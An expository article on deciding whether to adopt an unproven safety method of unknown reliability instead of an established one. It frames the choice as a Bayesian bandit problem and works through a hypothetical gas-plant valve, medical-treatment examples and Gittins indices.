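# Adopting an unproven safety method when its reliability is unknown

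## The choice between a proven method and an unproven one

A safety method is anything people use to keep a hazard from doing harm, such as a drug, a valve, an inspection routine or a shutdown procedure. Sometimes a person must choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one whose success rate is unknown. If the chosen method will be used only once, the person only has to compare the known rate with an estimate of the unknown one. If it will be used many times, the first use of the new method also provides evidence that can improve later choices. Statisticians call this a bandit problem and have studied it since the 1930s, mostly with medical treatments in mind.

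An imaginary gas plant has a valve that must close whenever the pressure in a pipe surges. According to years of plant records, the valve closes in 90% of surges. A manufacturer offers a new valve that will close in 98% of surges if its engineers have understood the conditions in the pipe, but in only 50% if they have misunderstood them. The engineers are 75% sure they are right, and the new valve has never been through a real surge. Should the plant fit it?

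### The terms of the problem

A few terms and symbols are enough to state the choice exactly.

- A success is a use in which the method does its job, here a surge in which the valve closes. Every other use is a failure.
- The letter s stands for the probability that the established method succeeds in any one use. For the old valve, s = 0.9.
- The letter p stands for the same probability for the new method. It has a definite value, either 0.98 or 0.50, but the plant does not know which.
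- The horizon, N, is the number of uses that the decision will govern, the present one included. If the plant expects ten surges before it rebuilds the pipe, N = 10.
- The prior is the set of probabilities that the plant gives to the possible values of p before it sees an outcome: 75% for 0.98 and 25% for 0.50. The posterior is the revised set afterwards.
- An expected value is an average in which each possible value counts in proportion to its probability. The expected value of p, or the mean of the prior, is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.86.

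Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each possible value of p by the probability of the observed outcome under that value, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Among 1,000 plants in the same position, for example, 750 would have a good valve and 250 a poor one. In the first surge, 735 of the good valves and 125 of the poor ones would close. Of the 860 plants whose valve closed, 735, or 85%, have a good one. Of the 140 plants whose valve stayed open, only 15, or about 11%, have a good one. The mean of p rises from 0.86 to 0.91 after a success and drops to 0.55 after a failure.

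Chernoff (1967), in *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials*, wrote the problem down in this form, with a standard drug, a new drug and a horizon of N patients. If doctors use the new method n times and the established one for the other N − n uses, the expected number of successes is

np + (N − n)s = Ns + n(p − s).

The term Ns is the expected number of successes with the established method alone, and n(p − s) is the expected gain or loss from using the new one n times. Over ten surges, with the new valve in place for four of them, the plant can expect 9 + 4 × 0.08 = 9.32 closings if the valve is good and 9 − 4 × 0.40 = 7.4 if it is poor. If the plant knew p, it would set n at either 10 or 0. Since it does not, it can let n depend on the results, keeping the new valve while it closes and refitting the old one once failures suggest the new one is worse. Chernoff seeks a stopping rule that maximizes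 the expected value of n(p − s).

All this assumes that p stays the same from one use to the next and that each outcome is known before the next use begins. The second assumption is more realistic for a valve than for a cancer drug. Berry (1976), in *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials*, made it for patients but immediately acknowledged that it is rarely realistic.

### One use and no later ones

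Suppose the plant will face a single surge and then close down. It has to choose n = 0 or n = 1 before it sees any results, so the expected gain from the new valve is the prior mean minus s, or 0.86 − 0.90 = −0.04. The plant should therefore keep the old valve. Berry gives the same rule for a trial with one patient, who should get the treatment with the higher expected probability of success.

A good new valve raises the probability of closing by 0.08, and a poor one lowers it by 0.40. Because the possible loss is five times the possible gain, the odds that the valve is good must be at least five to one, a probability of about 83%, to justify trying it. At this threshold for a single use, trying the new method and staying with the established one are equally good. The engineers are 75% sure that the valve is good, which is below the threshold.

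In a one-time choice between a proven method and an unproven one, only the mean of the prior over the unproven method's reliability matters. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, a critique of how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) compare two treatments. One restores health with a known probability of 0.5. The other has an unknown probability of success, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, so its mean is also 0.5. For a single period of treatment, they hold, the patient should be indifferent between them. The patient will either recover or remain ill, and the chance of recovery is 0.5 with either treatment. This is true even for a patient who strongly dislikes risk, since both treatments are equally likely to fail. Many people would still prefer the known 0.5 because of ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to act on probabilities they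 are unsure of.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser also describe a real choice of this kind. Doctors treating Zeckhauser's wife for advanced breast cancer were reluctant to attempt a bone marrow transplant, because the procedure itself kills 4% of patients. Pressed for an estimate of the benefit, they guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by ten percentage points. The couple subtracted one figure from the other and went ahead for an expected gain of six points. The ten was a guess, and the true figure might have been three or twenty, but she would have the transplant only once. If ten was a fair average of the possibilities, the width of the guess had no bearing on the decision. (She recovered, though one recovery could not show whether the guess was right.)

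The rule assumes that a failure counts the same whichever method produced it, but people often weigh failures differently. Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that regulators and many patients regard a death from taking a drug as worse than a death from going without one. They represent the difference by a weight, w, on the harm that the drug does. A patient with w = 1.5 would accept a drug with a 10% risk of killing him only if it had at least a 15% chance of saving him. The same weight on the harm from a poor new valve would raise the required odds from 5:1 to 7.5:1, and the threshold from 83% to 88%. Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour w = 1 because it gives the greatest probability of staying alive. That seems right for the workers at the plant, because an open valve does them the same harm whether it is the old one or the new one. A manager who expects blame only for the new valve's failures may give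 those failures more weight.

Another departure from the rule is to replace the mean with a pessimistic estimate. The US Environmental Protection Agency sometimes does this by using the upper end of the plausible range for several quantities in one risk calculation. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that multiplying these values gives a figure beyond the 99th percentile of the actual risk. This practice penalizes new methods most, because a pessimistic estimate falls further below the mean when less is known about the method. It can therefore favor a better-documented method over one that is better on average.

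### Design flaws and chance failures

A mean of 0.9 can represent very different states of knowledge. A valve's spring may be too weak for the pressure in its pipe. If it is, the valve will stay open in every surge. This is a design flaw, which makes the method fail every time. A valve with a sound spring may still stick when grit happens to lodge in the seat. This is a chance failure, which affects only some uses.

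In the all-or-nothing case, the purest case of doubt about design, the new method either always works, with probability q, or never works. If q = 0.9, a new valve has a 0.9 probability of working on its first use, the same as a valve whose design is certain to be sound but which fails in one surge in ten because of grit. The table compares these two valves when the plant keeps the same valve for ten surges.

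| | Chance failures only (p = 0.9) | All-or-nothing (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| First use succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| Second use succeeds, if the first did | 90% | 100% |
| Second use succeeds, if the first failed | 90% | 0% |
| All ten uses succeed | 35% | 90% |
| All ten uses fail | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Expected successes in ten uses | 9 | 9 |

Even over ten surges, both valves have the same expected number of successes if the plant never changes valves. The difference between them matters when the plant can switch after seeing a failure. A plant with the all-or-nothing valve would go back to the old one after a single failure and so avoid most of the damage from a flaw. A failure of the grit-prone valve is no reason to switch, because the chance of failure at the next surge stays the same.

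Most new methods lie somewhere between these extremes. One example is the valve that might close in 98% or in 50% of surges. If the engineers have misunderstood it, their mistake will persist through every surge, but even a good valve sometimes sticks and a poor one often closes. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give figures for two other intermediate cases, which start from the same estimated success rate of 0.5 but differ in how much one patient's result changes it. If every success rate was equally probable beforehand, one success raises the probability of a second to 0.67. If the prior instead carries as much information as 200 earlier trials with 100 successes, one success raises it only to 0.502.

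An engineer who is "90% confident that it will work" may have either picture in mind. To find out which, one can ask the engineer how likely the valve would be to work in a second surge if it had stayed open in the first. An answer close to 90% means the doubt is about grit, while an answer close to zero means it is about the spring.

### Where the problem came from

*On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (Thompson, 1933) contains the earliest statement of the problem, according to the history in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019). Thompson wrote that when someone has to act before more data can come in, "there can be no objection to the use of data, however meagre".

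Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem again, apparently without knowing Thompson's work, using two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. The player only has to choose which coin to toss next and never has to say which is better. Robbins analyzed a very crude rule, which is to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. In the long run, this rule costs the player at most about 17 cents a toss compared with always tossing the better coin, while picking a coin at random and sticking to it can cost 50 cents.

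In 1956, Bradt, Johnson and Karlin introduced the name "two-armed bandit" for this problem, and Bellman called it the "two-machine problem". Berry and Fristedt (1979) explain in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* that the two papers also valued later uses differently. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin gave equal weight to a fixed number of uses and none to later ones, while Bellman reduced the weight by a constant factor with each use. Equal weights suit the gas plant, where a surge next year can do as much harm as a surge today.

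"One-armed bandit" is old slang for a slot machine, which has one lever and takes its players' money. A choice between two levers with unknown odds is called a two-armed bandit. When the odds on one lever are known, the gambler can learn only about the other, and statisticians call the problem a one-armed bandit. Chernoff's formula shows why the name fits. If s is subtracted from the result of every use, the established method always scores zero. With s = 0.9, each success of the new method then wins 0.1 and each failure loses 0.9. Returning to the established method is the same as leaving the machine, so the only decision is when to stop playing. Chernoff notes that a factory inspector faces the same problem when deciding how many items in a batch to check before shipping the rest unchecked.

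### What a second use changes

For a single surge, the gas plant should keep its old valve, which has a 0.90 probability of working, against 0.86 for the new one. The new valve may be the better choice if the decision covers many surges. Berry points out that it can be right to start with a new treatment even when its expected probability of success is lower, because later patients benefit from what is learned from the first ones. The choice therefore also depends on how much one or two surges would reveal about the new valve. One outcome can settle whether the valve always works or never does, but it barely changes a confident estimate of its reliability. The operators also need to consider whether the plant would survive a failure and whether they could then reinstall the old valve. Finally, operators of other plants may be considering the same valve, and each would prefer to learn from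 another plant's first surge.

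## How the number of later uses changes the threshold

Suppose the new valve is all-or-nothing and its design is sound with probability q. The plant expects N surges and can refit the old valve after any of them. One surge with the new valve shows whether its design is sound, so the plant has two plans to compare. It can keep the old valve throughout, or it can fit the new one for the first surge, then keep it if it closes and refit the old one if it doesn't.

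- With the old valve throughout, the plant can expect Ns closings.
- If it tries the new valve and the design is sound, the valve closes in all N surges.
- If it tries the new valve and the design is flawed, the first surge ends in a failure. The old valve then deals with the other N − 1 surges, for (N − 1)s expected closings.

On average, the trial therefore yields qN + (1 − q)(N − 1)s closings. Subtracting Ns gives the expected gain from the trial:

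qN + (1 − q)(N − 1)s − Ns = qN(1 − s) − (1 − q)s.

A sound valve gains 1 − s at each of N surges, while a flawed one loses s once. The trial beats never trying when the gain is positive, which means

q/(1 − q) > s/(N(1 − s)).

With s = 0.9, q must be at least 0.90 if the plant expects one surge, 0.47 if it expects ten and 0.083 if it expects a hundred. At a hundred surges, the plant should therefore try a valve that has only a 10% chance of working, because it would lose 0.9 of a closing on average if the valve failed and gain ten if it worked.

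The table shows the threshold for q at other values of s.

| Success rate of the established method | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.083 | 0.0089 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The quantity N(1 − s) is the number of failures expected from the established method over the whole horizon. If that number is one, the new method needs roughly even odds, whether the horizon is ten uses or a thousand. A long horizon therefore lowers the threshold only slightly when the established method hardly ever fails. If a plant's old valve fails once in a thousand surges, its operators would need to be 91% sure of the new one even with a hundred surges ahead.

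### Losses and gains of other sizes

The same argument works when the stakes are not simply one success or one failure. Let g be the gain per use if the new method is good, and c the loss from a failed first use if it is bad. The expected gain from a trial is qNg − (1 − q)c, so the odds must exceed

c/(Ng).

In the all-or-nothing case, c = s and g = 1 − s. The loss c can also include the cost of refitting the old valve or any extra weight the plant gives to harm from a new device. Even with these additions, a long enough horizon can lower the required odds to any level.

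The plant pays some costs, like the price of the new valve and a day's shutdown to fit it, whether or not the valve works. If these come to k, measured in closings, the condition becomes q(Ng − k) > (1 − q)(c + k). No value of q satisfies this unless Ng is greater than k. With s = 0.9 and ten surges, even a perfect valve gains only one closing in total, so the plant should not buy it if buying and fitting it costs as much as one failure.

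The formula assumes that a single use shows whether the method is good, and that the adopter sees the outcome in time and is free to go back. The valve that closes in either 98% or 50% of surges does not meet the first condition. With c = 0.40, g = 0.08 and N = 10, the formula gives odds of one to two, a probability of 33%. This is too low because a poor valve has an even chance of closing in the first surge, and the plant would then keep it.

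### Working backwards from the last use

When one use reveals little about a method's reliability, the plant has to plan for every sequence of outcomes. The standard technique is backward induction. The plant starts with the last use, where only the expected success rates matter, and finds the better choice for each possible record of earlier outcomes. Those choices determine the value of each record with one use left, which the plant then uses to find the best choice with two uses left, and so on back to the first use. At each step, Yu (2011), in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, defines the value of choosing a method as its expected success at that use plus the expected value of the best plan afterwards.

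If a new method's success rate is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the probability that the next use succeeds after a successes and b failures is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). This probability is 1/2 before the first use, and it moves to 2/3 after one success or 1/3 after one failure. Two successes raise it to 3/4, while one success and one failure return it to 1/2.

With one use, the new method is worth trying only if s is below the break-even value of 1/2, where the two methods are equally good to start with.

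With two uses, begin with the second. If the first use succeeded, the new method has a 2/3 chance of succeeding again, so it is the better choice as long as s is below 2/3. If the first use failed, the chance is 1/3 and the established method is better as long as s is above that. For s in this range, starting with the new method yields

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × s = 5/6 + s/2

expected successes. Using the established method twice yields 2s. The two are equal when 3s/2 = 5/6, or s = 5/9, about 0.556.

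With three uses, there are two left after the first outcome.

- If the first use succeeded, a second use of the new method succeeds with probability 2/3. Another success would raise the chance for the last use to 3/4, while a failure would lower it to 1/2 and make the established method the better choice. Carrying on therefore yields 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × s = 7/6 + s/3, which beats 2s whenever s is below 0.7.
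- If the first use failed, trying the new method again yields at most 1/3 + s when s is above 1/2. This is less than the 2s from going back at once.

Starting with the new method is thus worth

1/2 + 1/2 × (7/6 + s/3) + 1/2 × 2s = 13/12 + 7s/6.

Setting this equal to 3s gives s = 13/22, about 0.591. The same procedure gives 0.616 for four uses and 0.698 for ten. With ten uses ahead, a method with an expected success rate of 50% is worth trying instead of one that works 69% of the time.

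Under the best plan for ten uses, the adopter should tolerate a failure more readily after a good record. When s is just under 0.698, the adopter should go back if any of the first three uses fails. If all three succeed, the adopter should continue even if the fourth fails, although the new method's estimated success rate is then only 0.667. Viscusi and Zeckhauser make the same point about medical treatments: over many periods, it can be better to stay for a while with an uncertain treatment that looks inferior.

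Viscusi and Zeckhauser's worked example extends the choice between a treatment with a known success rate of 0.5 and one with a uniform prior to two periods. A patient who takes the first treatment twice can expect one healthy period. A patient who starts with the second, stays with it after a success and switches to the first after a failure can expect 1/2 × (1 + 2/3) + 1/2 × 1/2 = 13/12 healthy periods, or about 1.083. (The paper prints 1.085 because it rounds 2/3 to 0.67.) Both treatments start with the same expected success rate, so the extra 1/12 comes entirely from the chance to switch. Viscusi and Zeckhauser add that the advantage per period grows with the number of periods. With three periods, the patient can expect 5/3 healthy ones instead of 3/2, and the gain per period rises from 0.042 to 0.056.

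To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the gas plant's new valve is either good, working at 98% of surges, or poor, working at 50%. *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (Kelley, 1974) characterizes the best policy for two-valued priors like this one over a fixed number of uses. Suppose also that the plant fits the valve and keeps it until it first fails. Over three surges, a good valve stays for 1 + 0.98 + 0.96 = 2.94 surges on average and gains 0.08 at each, or 0.235 in all. A poor one stays for 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 surges on average and loses 0.40 at each, or 0.70 in all. If there is a 75% chance that the valve is good, the average gain is 0.75 × 0.235 − 0.25 × 0.70, which is just above zero.

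The plant should therefore keep the old valve if it expects one or two surges and try the new one if it expects three or more. A trial is justified only if the new valve is likely enough to be good, and that threshold falls from 83% for one surge to 79% for two, just under 75% for three and about 52% for ten. Over ten surges, trying the new valve and switching back after its first failure yields 9.35 expected closings, compared with 9 for using the old valve throughout and 8.6 for using the new one throughout.

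### Why going back is final

In all these plans, an adopter who returns to the established method stays with it. Berry and Fristedt proved that this holds for any prior, provided that the weights on later uses meet a condition they call regularity. The adopter learns nothing about the new method by using the established one, and so has the same beliefs at the next use but fewer uses left in which to benefit from a discovery. A trial that was not worth making with ten uses left therefore cannot be worth making with nine.

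At each use, the remaining weight is the total weight of that use and all later ones. The weights are regular if the fraction of the remaining weight that belongs to later uses never rises from one use to the next. With ten equal uses, this fraction is 9/10 at the first use, 8/9 at the second and 7/8 at the third, and it keeps falling, so the weights are regular. They are also regular if each use has a constant fraction of the weight of the one before.

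The condition fails when the present use matters unusually much. Suppose a maintenance crew will be working beside the pipe during the next surge, so a failure then would do ten times the usual harm. Ten ordinary surges will follow. The plant has an old valve with s = 0.9 and an all-or-nothing new one with q = 0.6. Trying the new valve at once would gain 0.1 × 20 if it is sound and lose 0.9 × 10 if it is flawed, an expected loss of 2.4 ordinary failures. Using the old valve until the crew has left and then trying the new one is the right plan, because it has an expected gain of 0.24.

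If the weights are regular, using the old method now and trying the new one later is never better than trying the new one immediately, unless information about the new method arrives from elsewhere in the meantime, such as a manufacturer's test or another plant's experience.

Finality also means that the best plan sometimes discards a good method. If the plant drops the new valve at its first failure, a good valve has a 17% chance of failing within the first nine surges and being discarded. The plant accepts this risk because finding out for certain whether the valve is good would take too many surges with one that might be poor. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2018), in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, show that an adopter who follows the best plan with several unknown methods uses all but one of them only a finite number of times, even if the series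 never ends.

### The mean, the spread and the horizon

Yu proves for a broad family of problems that the break-even value rises with the mean of the prior and, if the mean stays the same, falls as the prior's weight increases. The weight is the number of past observations that the prior is equivalent to. Among methods with the same expected success rate, those the adopter knows less about are therefore more worth trying.

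The table gives the break-even value of s for three new methods, all with an expected success rate of 0.5. The first either always works or never works, the second has a uniform prior, and the third has a prior equivalent to 200 earlier trials with 100 successes.

| Horizon | All-or-nothing (q = 0.5) | Uniform prior | 200 earlier trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 use | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 uses | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.501 |
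| 3 uses | 0.750 | 0.591 | 0.501 |
| 10 uses | 0.909 | 0.698 | 0.504 |

For a single use, the spread of possible reliabilities makes no difference. Over ten uses, the all-or-nothing method is worth trying even if the established method works 90% of the time, while the well-documented one is worth trying only if the established method works no more than about 50% of the time. The adopter can keep using a method if the trial goes well and drop it if it goes badly, so a wider spread raises the possible gain without raising the possible loss to match. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that learning can matter even under a fairly tight prior if the horizon is very long.

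Yu's result depends on a particular measure of how much the adopter knows. Herschkorn conjectured in 1997 that, more generally, any widening of the prior around the same mean raises the break-even value, and this was still an open question when Yu wrote. The ordering for the priors in the table is not in doubt.

Yu also proves that if the two methods are equally good to start with and the adopter tries the new one, a first result below the prior mean makes the established method the better choice from then on. When the only outcomes are success and failure, an adopter who starts with s exactly at the break-even value should therefore return to the established method if the first use fails, however long the horizon. The result does not cover a failure after a run of successes. The adopter may have reason to tolerate such a failure, as in the plan for ten uses.

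### Horizons that are uncertain or discounted

The plant rarely knows how many surges it will face. One way to allow for this is to give each later use a constant fraction of the weight of the one before. This fraction is the discount factor, here written γ. If γ = 0.9, the second use counts 0.9, the third 0.81, and so on without end. The total weight is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

or 10 in this example. The same weights arise if every use counts fully but there is a 10% chance after each one that the series will end. The expected number of uses is then ten, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of N in the odds formula, and the odds must exceed c(1 − γ)/g. For an all-or-nothing method and s = 0.9, the threshold for q is again 0.47 at γ = 0.9 and 0.083 at γ = 0.99.

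For other forms of uncertainty about the horizon, the expected number of uses is still enough to decide between trying now and never trying, but it may not give the best plan, because the regularity condition can fail. Suppose the plant will face either one surge or nineteen, with equal probability, for an average of ten. If s = 0.9 and q = 0.6, trying the all-or-nothing valve in the first surge gains 0.24 of a closing on average. Waiting to see whether a second surge comes gains 0.36, because the plant then tries the valve only when eighteen surges remain and avoids risking a failure when there is just one. If the series instead has a constant chance of ending after each use, there is no such reason to wait, because reaching another use doesn't change how many more the plant should expect.

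Under constant discounting, the break-even value is called the Gittins index, after the statistician John Gittins, who used it in the 1970s to solve the problem of choosing among several unknown options. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, defines a risky option's index as the known, fixed reward a safe option would have to offer for a person to be indifferent between the two at the start. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the general idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. For a choice between an unproven method and an established one, the rule is to try the unproven one if its index is above s.

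Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, gives an equivalent definition of the index. Any rule for when to stop using the new method yields a ratio of expected discounted successes to expected discounted uses up to that point, and the index is the highest ratio that any such rule can achieve. For a uniform prior and γ = 0.9, stopping at the first failure yields 1.73 expected discounted successes in 2.56 expected discounted uses, a ratio of 0.677. Rules that tolerate a failure after a run of successes raise the ratio to 0.703.

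Exact values have to be computed numerically, by applying backward induction over a long finite horizon and adjusting the safe reward until the two options are equally good. Edwards calculated the index for 5,151 records of successes and failures in just over four minutes. For a uniform prior, the index is 0.7029 at γ = 0.9 and 0.8699 at γ = 0.99. So with about a hundred uses to come, an adopter who knows nothing about a new method should try it even if the existing method works 86% of the time.

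The index changes quickly as results come in. *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces part of a table from Gittins's 1979 paper for γ = 0.75, in which a uniform prior counts as one win and one loss. The index starts at 0.6211, rises to 0.7465 after a success and falls to 0.4256 after a failure. The starting value is close to the 0.616 for a fixed horizon of four uses, the expected number at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0.9, the index is 0.703, close to the 0.698 for ten uses. For a uniform prior, an adopter who knows only roughly how long the series will last loses little by using either the index or the fixed-horizon value.

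A problem that Scully and Terenin take from economics shows why an option with a lower average can have a higher index. Someone can take a prize of 10 immediately, or first open one or both of two boxes for a fee of 1 each, but can keep only one prize. The first box holds 14 with probability 1/2, the second holds 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. The first box has the higher average and offers the larger expected improvement if the person may open only one. But its index is 12 and the second box's is 13, and the best plan is to open the second box first. An empty box costs only the fee, because the person can still take the prize of 10.

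*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) explains that if a plant has several unproven valves to choose from, choosing the one with the highest index is optimal only under constant discounting with no fixed end. In the paper's simulations with two options and short fixed horizons, this rule performed almost as well as the best plan. If the choice is between one unproven method and one established method, however, the break-even value determines the best choice under any regular weights.

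At very long horizons, the index depends more on how good the method might be than on how good it is on average. For normally distributed outcomes, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that the index approaches a high quantile of the posterior as γ approaches 1. A patient adopter then judges the new method by the highest success rate still plausible given the evidence.

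Even a patient adopter should sacrifice only a limited amount of success to experimentation. Rosenberg and colleagues measure experimentation by the expected success given up whenever someone uses a method that currently looks worse. Under the best plan, the expected total is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the difference between the average success rates of always choosing the better method and always choosing the worse one. For the gas plant's 98%-or-50% valve, always having the better valve would result in closure in 96% of surges on average, compared with 80% for always having the worse one. At γ = 0.9, the plant should therefore expect to give up at most 9 × 0.16 = 1.44 closings.

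### When the horizon is shorter than expected

A better method may replace both the old valve and the new one long before the plant has faced all the surges it planned for. If the plant expected N surges and only M occur before the replacement, it set the required odds too low by a factor of N/M. With s = 0.9 and a hundred planned surges, the plant would try any all-or-nothing valve with q above 0.083. If a replacement arrives after ten surges, the threshold should have been 0.47. With q = 0.2, a trial has an expected gain of 1.28 closings over a hundred surges but an expected loss of 0.52 over ten.

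The plant can correct this by counting only the uses expected before the replacement arrives. Suppose that after each surge there is a 5% chance that a better valve comes onto the market and the plant fits it. The expected number of surges before then, out of a possible hundred, is (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)/0.05, or about 20. This raises the threshold for q to 0.31, nearly four times the threshold based on all hundred surges.

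Underestimating the horizon can do more harm than overestimating it. Someone who overestimates it and tries a flawed method loses c once and then goes back to the old method, so the expected loss from a mistaken trial is at most c. Someone who underestimates it may give up a gain of g at every later use. If the plant plans for ten surges and faces a hundred, it will reject a valve with q = 0.4 and forgo an expected 3.46 closings. This favors a generous estimate of N when c is the loss from one ordinary failure. The argument no longer holds when a single failure could destroy the plant or when the old valve cannot go back in.

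How long the plant can use what it learns about the present valve also depends on the replacement's design. If the design is unrelated, that knowledge becomes useless when the new valve arrives. But if the replacement is an improved version with the same spring and seat, a surge that shows the spring is strong enough is evidence about both valves, so the horizon for that knowledge includes the surges the improved valve will face.

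## What a single trial can and cannot reveal

A surge shows something about a new valve's design only if a good valve and a poor one would be likely to respond to it differently. Even then, the plant gains nothing from the knowledge unless it could lead to a different decision later. A trial that is worth running therefore meets two conditions:

- Its outcomes are not equally probable with a reliable method and with an unreliable one.
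- At least one outcome would change a later choice.

An all-or-nothing valve meets the first condition perfectly. For most other methods, a single use is much weaker evidence.

### How far one outcome moves the odds

The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability if the method is reliable, divided by its probability if the method is unreliable. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

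A result with a likelihood ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged. The gas plant's new valve closes in 98% of surges if it is good and 50% if it is poor, so the ratio is 0.98/0.50 = 1.96 for a closing and 0.02/0.50 = 1/25 for a failure. Multiplying the engineers' initial odds of 3:1 that the valve is good by these ratios gives 5.88:1 after a closing and 0.12:1 after a failure. These odds correspond to the probabilities of 85% and 11% found earlier.

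The table gives the same figures for other pairs of success rates. The last column shows how many successes it takes to outweigh one failure.

| Success rate if reliable | Success rate if unreliable | A success multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by | Successes that outweigh one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 50 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 10 | 25 |
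| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 1.0009 | 10 | 2,558 |

In every row, a failure moves the odds much further than a success. A reliable method nearly always succeeds, but an unreliable one often does too, so a success does little to distinguish them. The ratio for a success cannot exceed one divided by the unreliable method's success rate. If that rate is 0.999, one success raises the odds by only about 0.1%, even if the reliable method never fails. The ratio for a failure has no such limit because it is one failure rate divided by the other, and one small rate can be many times larger than another.

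However, a failure reveals more than a success but is also rarer. Suppose a plant's operators consider success rates of 0.9999 and 0.999 equally likely. A failure on the first use would cut the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 9%, but only about one use in 1,800 will fail. A success would raise it to just 50.02%. The operators would need a long record without failures to tell the two rates apart, and a single trial will almost certainly leave their estimate nearly unchanged.

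Medical results can also be weak evidence because some patients recover without the treatment. Suppose Zeckhauser's wife had an even chance of survival without her transplant. The transplant carried a 4% risk of death, so with it she would survive with probability 0.56 if the doctors' guess of a ten-point benefit was right and 0.46 if there was no benefit. Her recovery would then favor the doctors' guess by a likelihood ratio of 0.56/0.46, or about 1.2.

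An adopter can learn more from one use by recording why the method failed, as well as whether it did. Suppose grit makes any new valve stick in 2% of surges, and a weak spring makes a poorly designed one fail in another 48%. If the engineers know only that the valve stayed open, the odds that its design is good fall by a factor of 25. If they take it apart and find grit in the seat, those odds don't change, because grit is equally likely to jam a good valve or a poor one. If they find that the spring gave way, the design is certainly poor, because only poor valves fail that way.

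### When earlier evidence outweighs the trial

A single outcome changes a firmly held estimate less than a tentative one. Suppose an adopter's prior has a mean of m and carries as much information as n earlier uses. One success then raises the mean to (nm + 1)/(n + 1), while one failure lowers it to nm/(n + 1). With a uniform prior (m = 0.5 and n = 2), the mean moves to 2/3 or 1/3, but with the prior that Viscusi and Zeckhauser base on 100 successes in 200 trials, it moves only to 101/201 or 100/201.

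If only one use remains after the trial, the result can change the choice only when s lies between these two means, which are 1/(n + 1) apart. Under a uniform prior, that range runs from 0.33 to 0.67. With 200 earlier trials, s would have to fall within a range half a percentage point wide. Even at s = 0.5, in the middle of both ranges, the trial raises the last use's probability of success by 0.083 under the uniform prior and by 0.0012 with the 200 earlier trials.

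An engineer with a strong prior can also remain confident after a failure. If they start with odds of 999:1 that the valve's success rate is 0.9999 rather than 0.999, their odds will still be about 100:1 after seeing it fail. Whether that is sensible depends on where the 999:1 came from. If it came from a calculation that no one has checked against a real surge, the engineer should probably have allowed for a third possibility, that the calculation is wrong and the valve fails often.

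Earlier evidence makes a new trial less informative only about the question that evidence addresses. Suppose 200 surges have shown that an older valve model closes 95% of the time, and the manufacturer now changes the spring. The engineers think there is a 10% chance that the new spring is too weak to work at all, and that otherwise the valve will perform like the older model. If the valve closes on the first surge, the engineers can rule out a weak spring, and the expected success rate rises from 85.5% to 95%. If it fails, the probability of a weak spring rises from 10% to 69%. The 200 earlier surges provide little evidence about the new spring, so the first surge with it is still a good test.

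### Outcomes that change a choice

Seeing more evidence cannot make a decision worse on average, provided that obtaining it involves no loss and the person reasons consistently. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces this result to a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good, and before him to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. This is because a person who has seen the evidence can still do whatever they would have done without it. They gain if some possible finding would lead them to do something better, and otherwise they gain nothing.

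Suppose the manufacturer offers the gas plant a free bench test that reproduces a surge exactly, and the plant will face only one real surge. Without the test, the plant would keep the old valve, which closes with probability 0.90. With the test, it would fit the new valve after a pass, which would raise that valve's expected success rate to 0.910, and keep the old one after a failure. The test would therefore raise the probability that the pipe is protected by 0.0088, from 0.90 to 0.9088.

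If the old valve worked in 95% of surges, the same test would be worthless. A pass would raise the new valve's expected success rate only to 0.910, so the plant would keep the old valve whatever the result. The test would also be worthless if the old valve worked in only half of surges, because the new valve would be the better choice even after failing the test, with an expected success rate of 0.551. In both cases, the engineers would learn as much about the new valve as before, but the result would not change which valve the plant uses.

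In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem may be false as a general rule. They would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to "make your act depend on the answer to a question", and they think looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing this. Making the plant's decision depend on the trial's result is the second of the two conditions for a worthwhile trial.

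Health economists decide which research to pay for by considering whether its results could change a decision. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* studies HIV programmes in sub-Saharan Africa in which patients take their drugs under supervision. It estimates that further research would be worth about $1.7 million on the programme's cost and $0.85 million on its effectiveness. It finds no value in better estimates of several other inputs, including the health gained and the chances of moving between stages of illness, because resolving the uncertainty in them would not have changed the decision.

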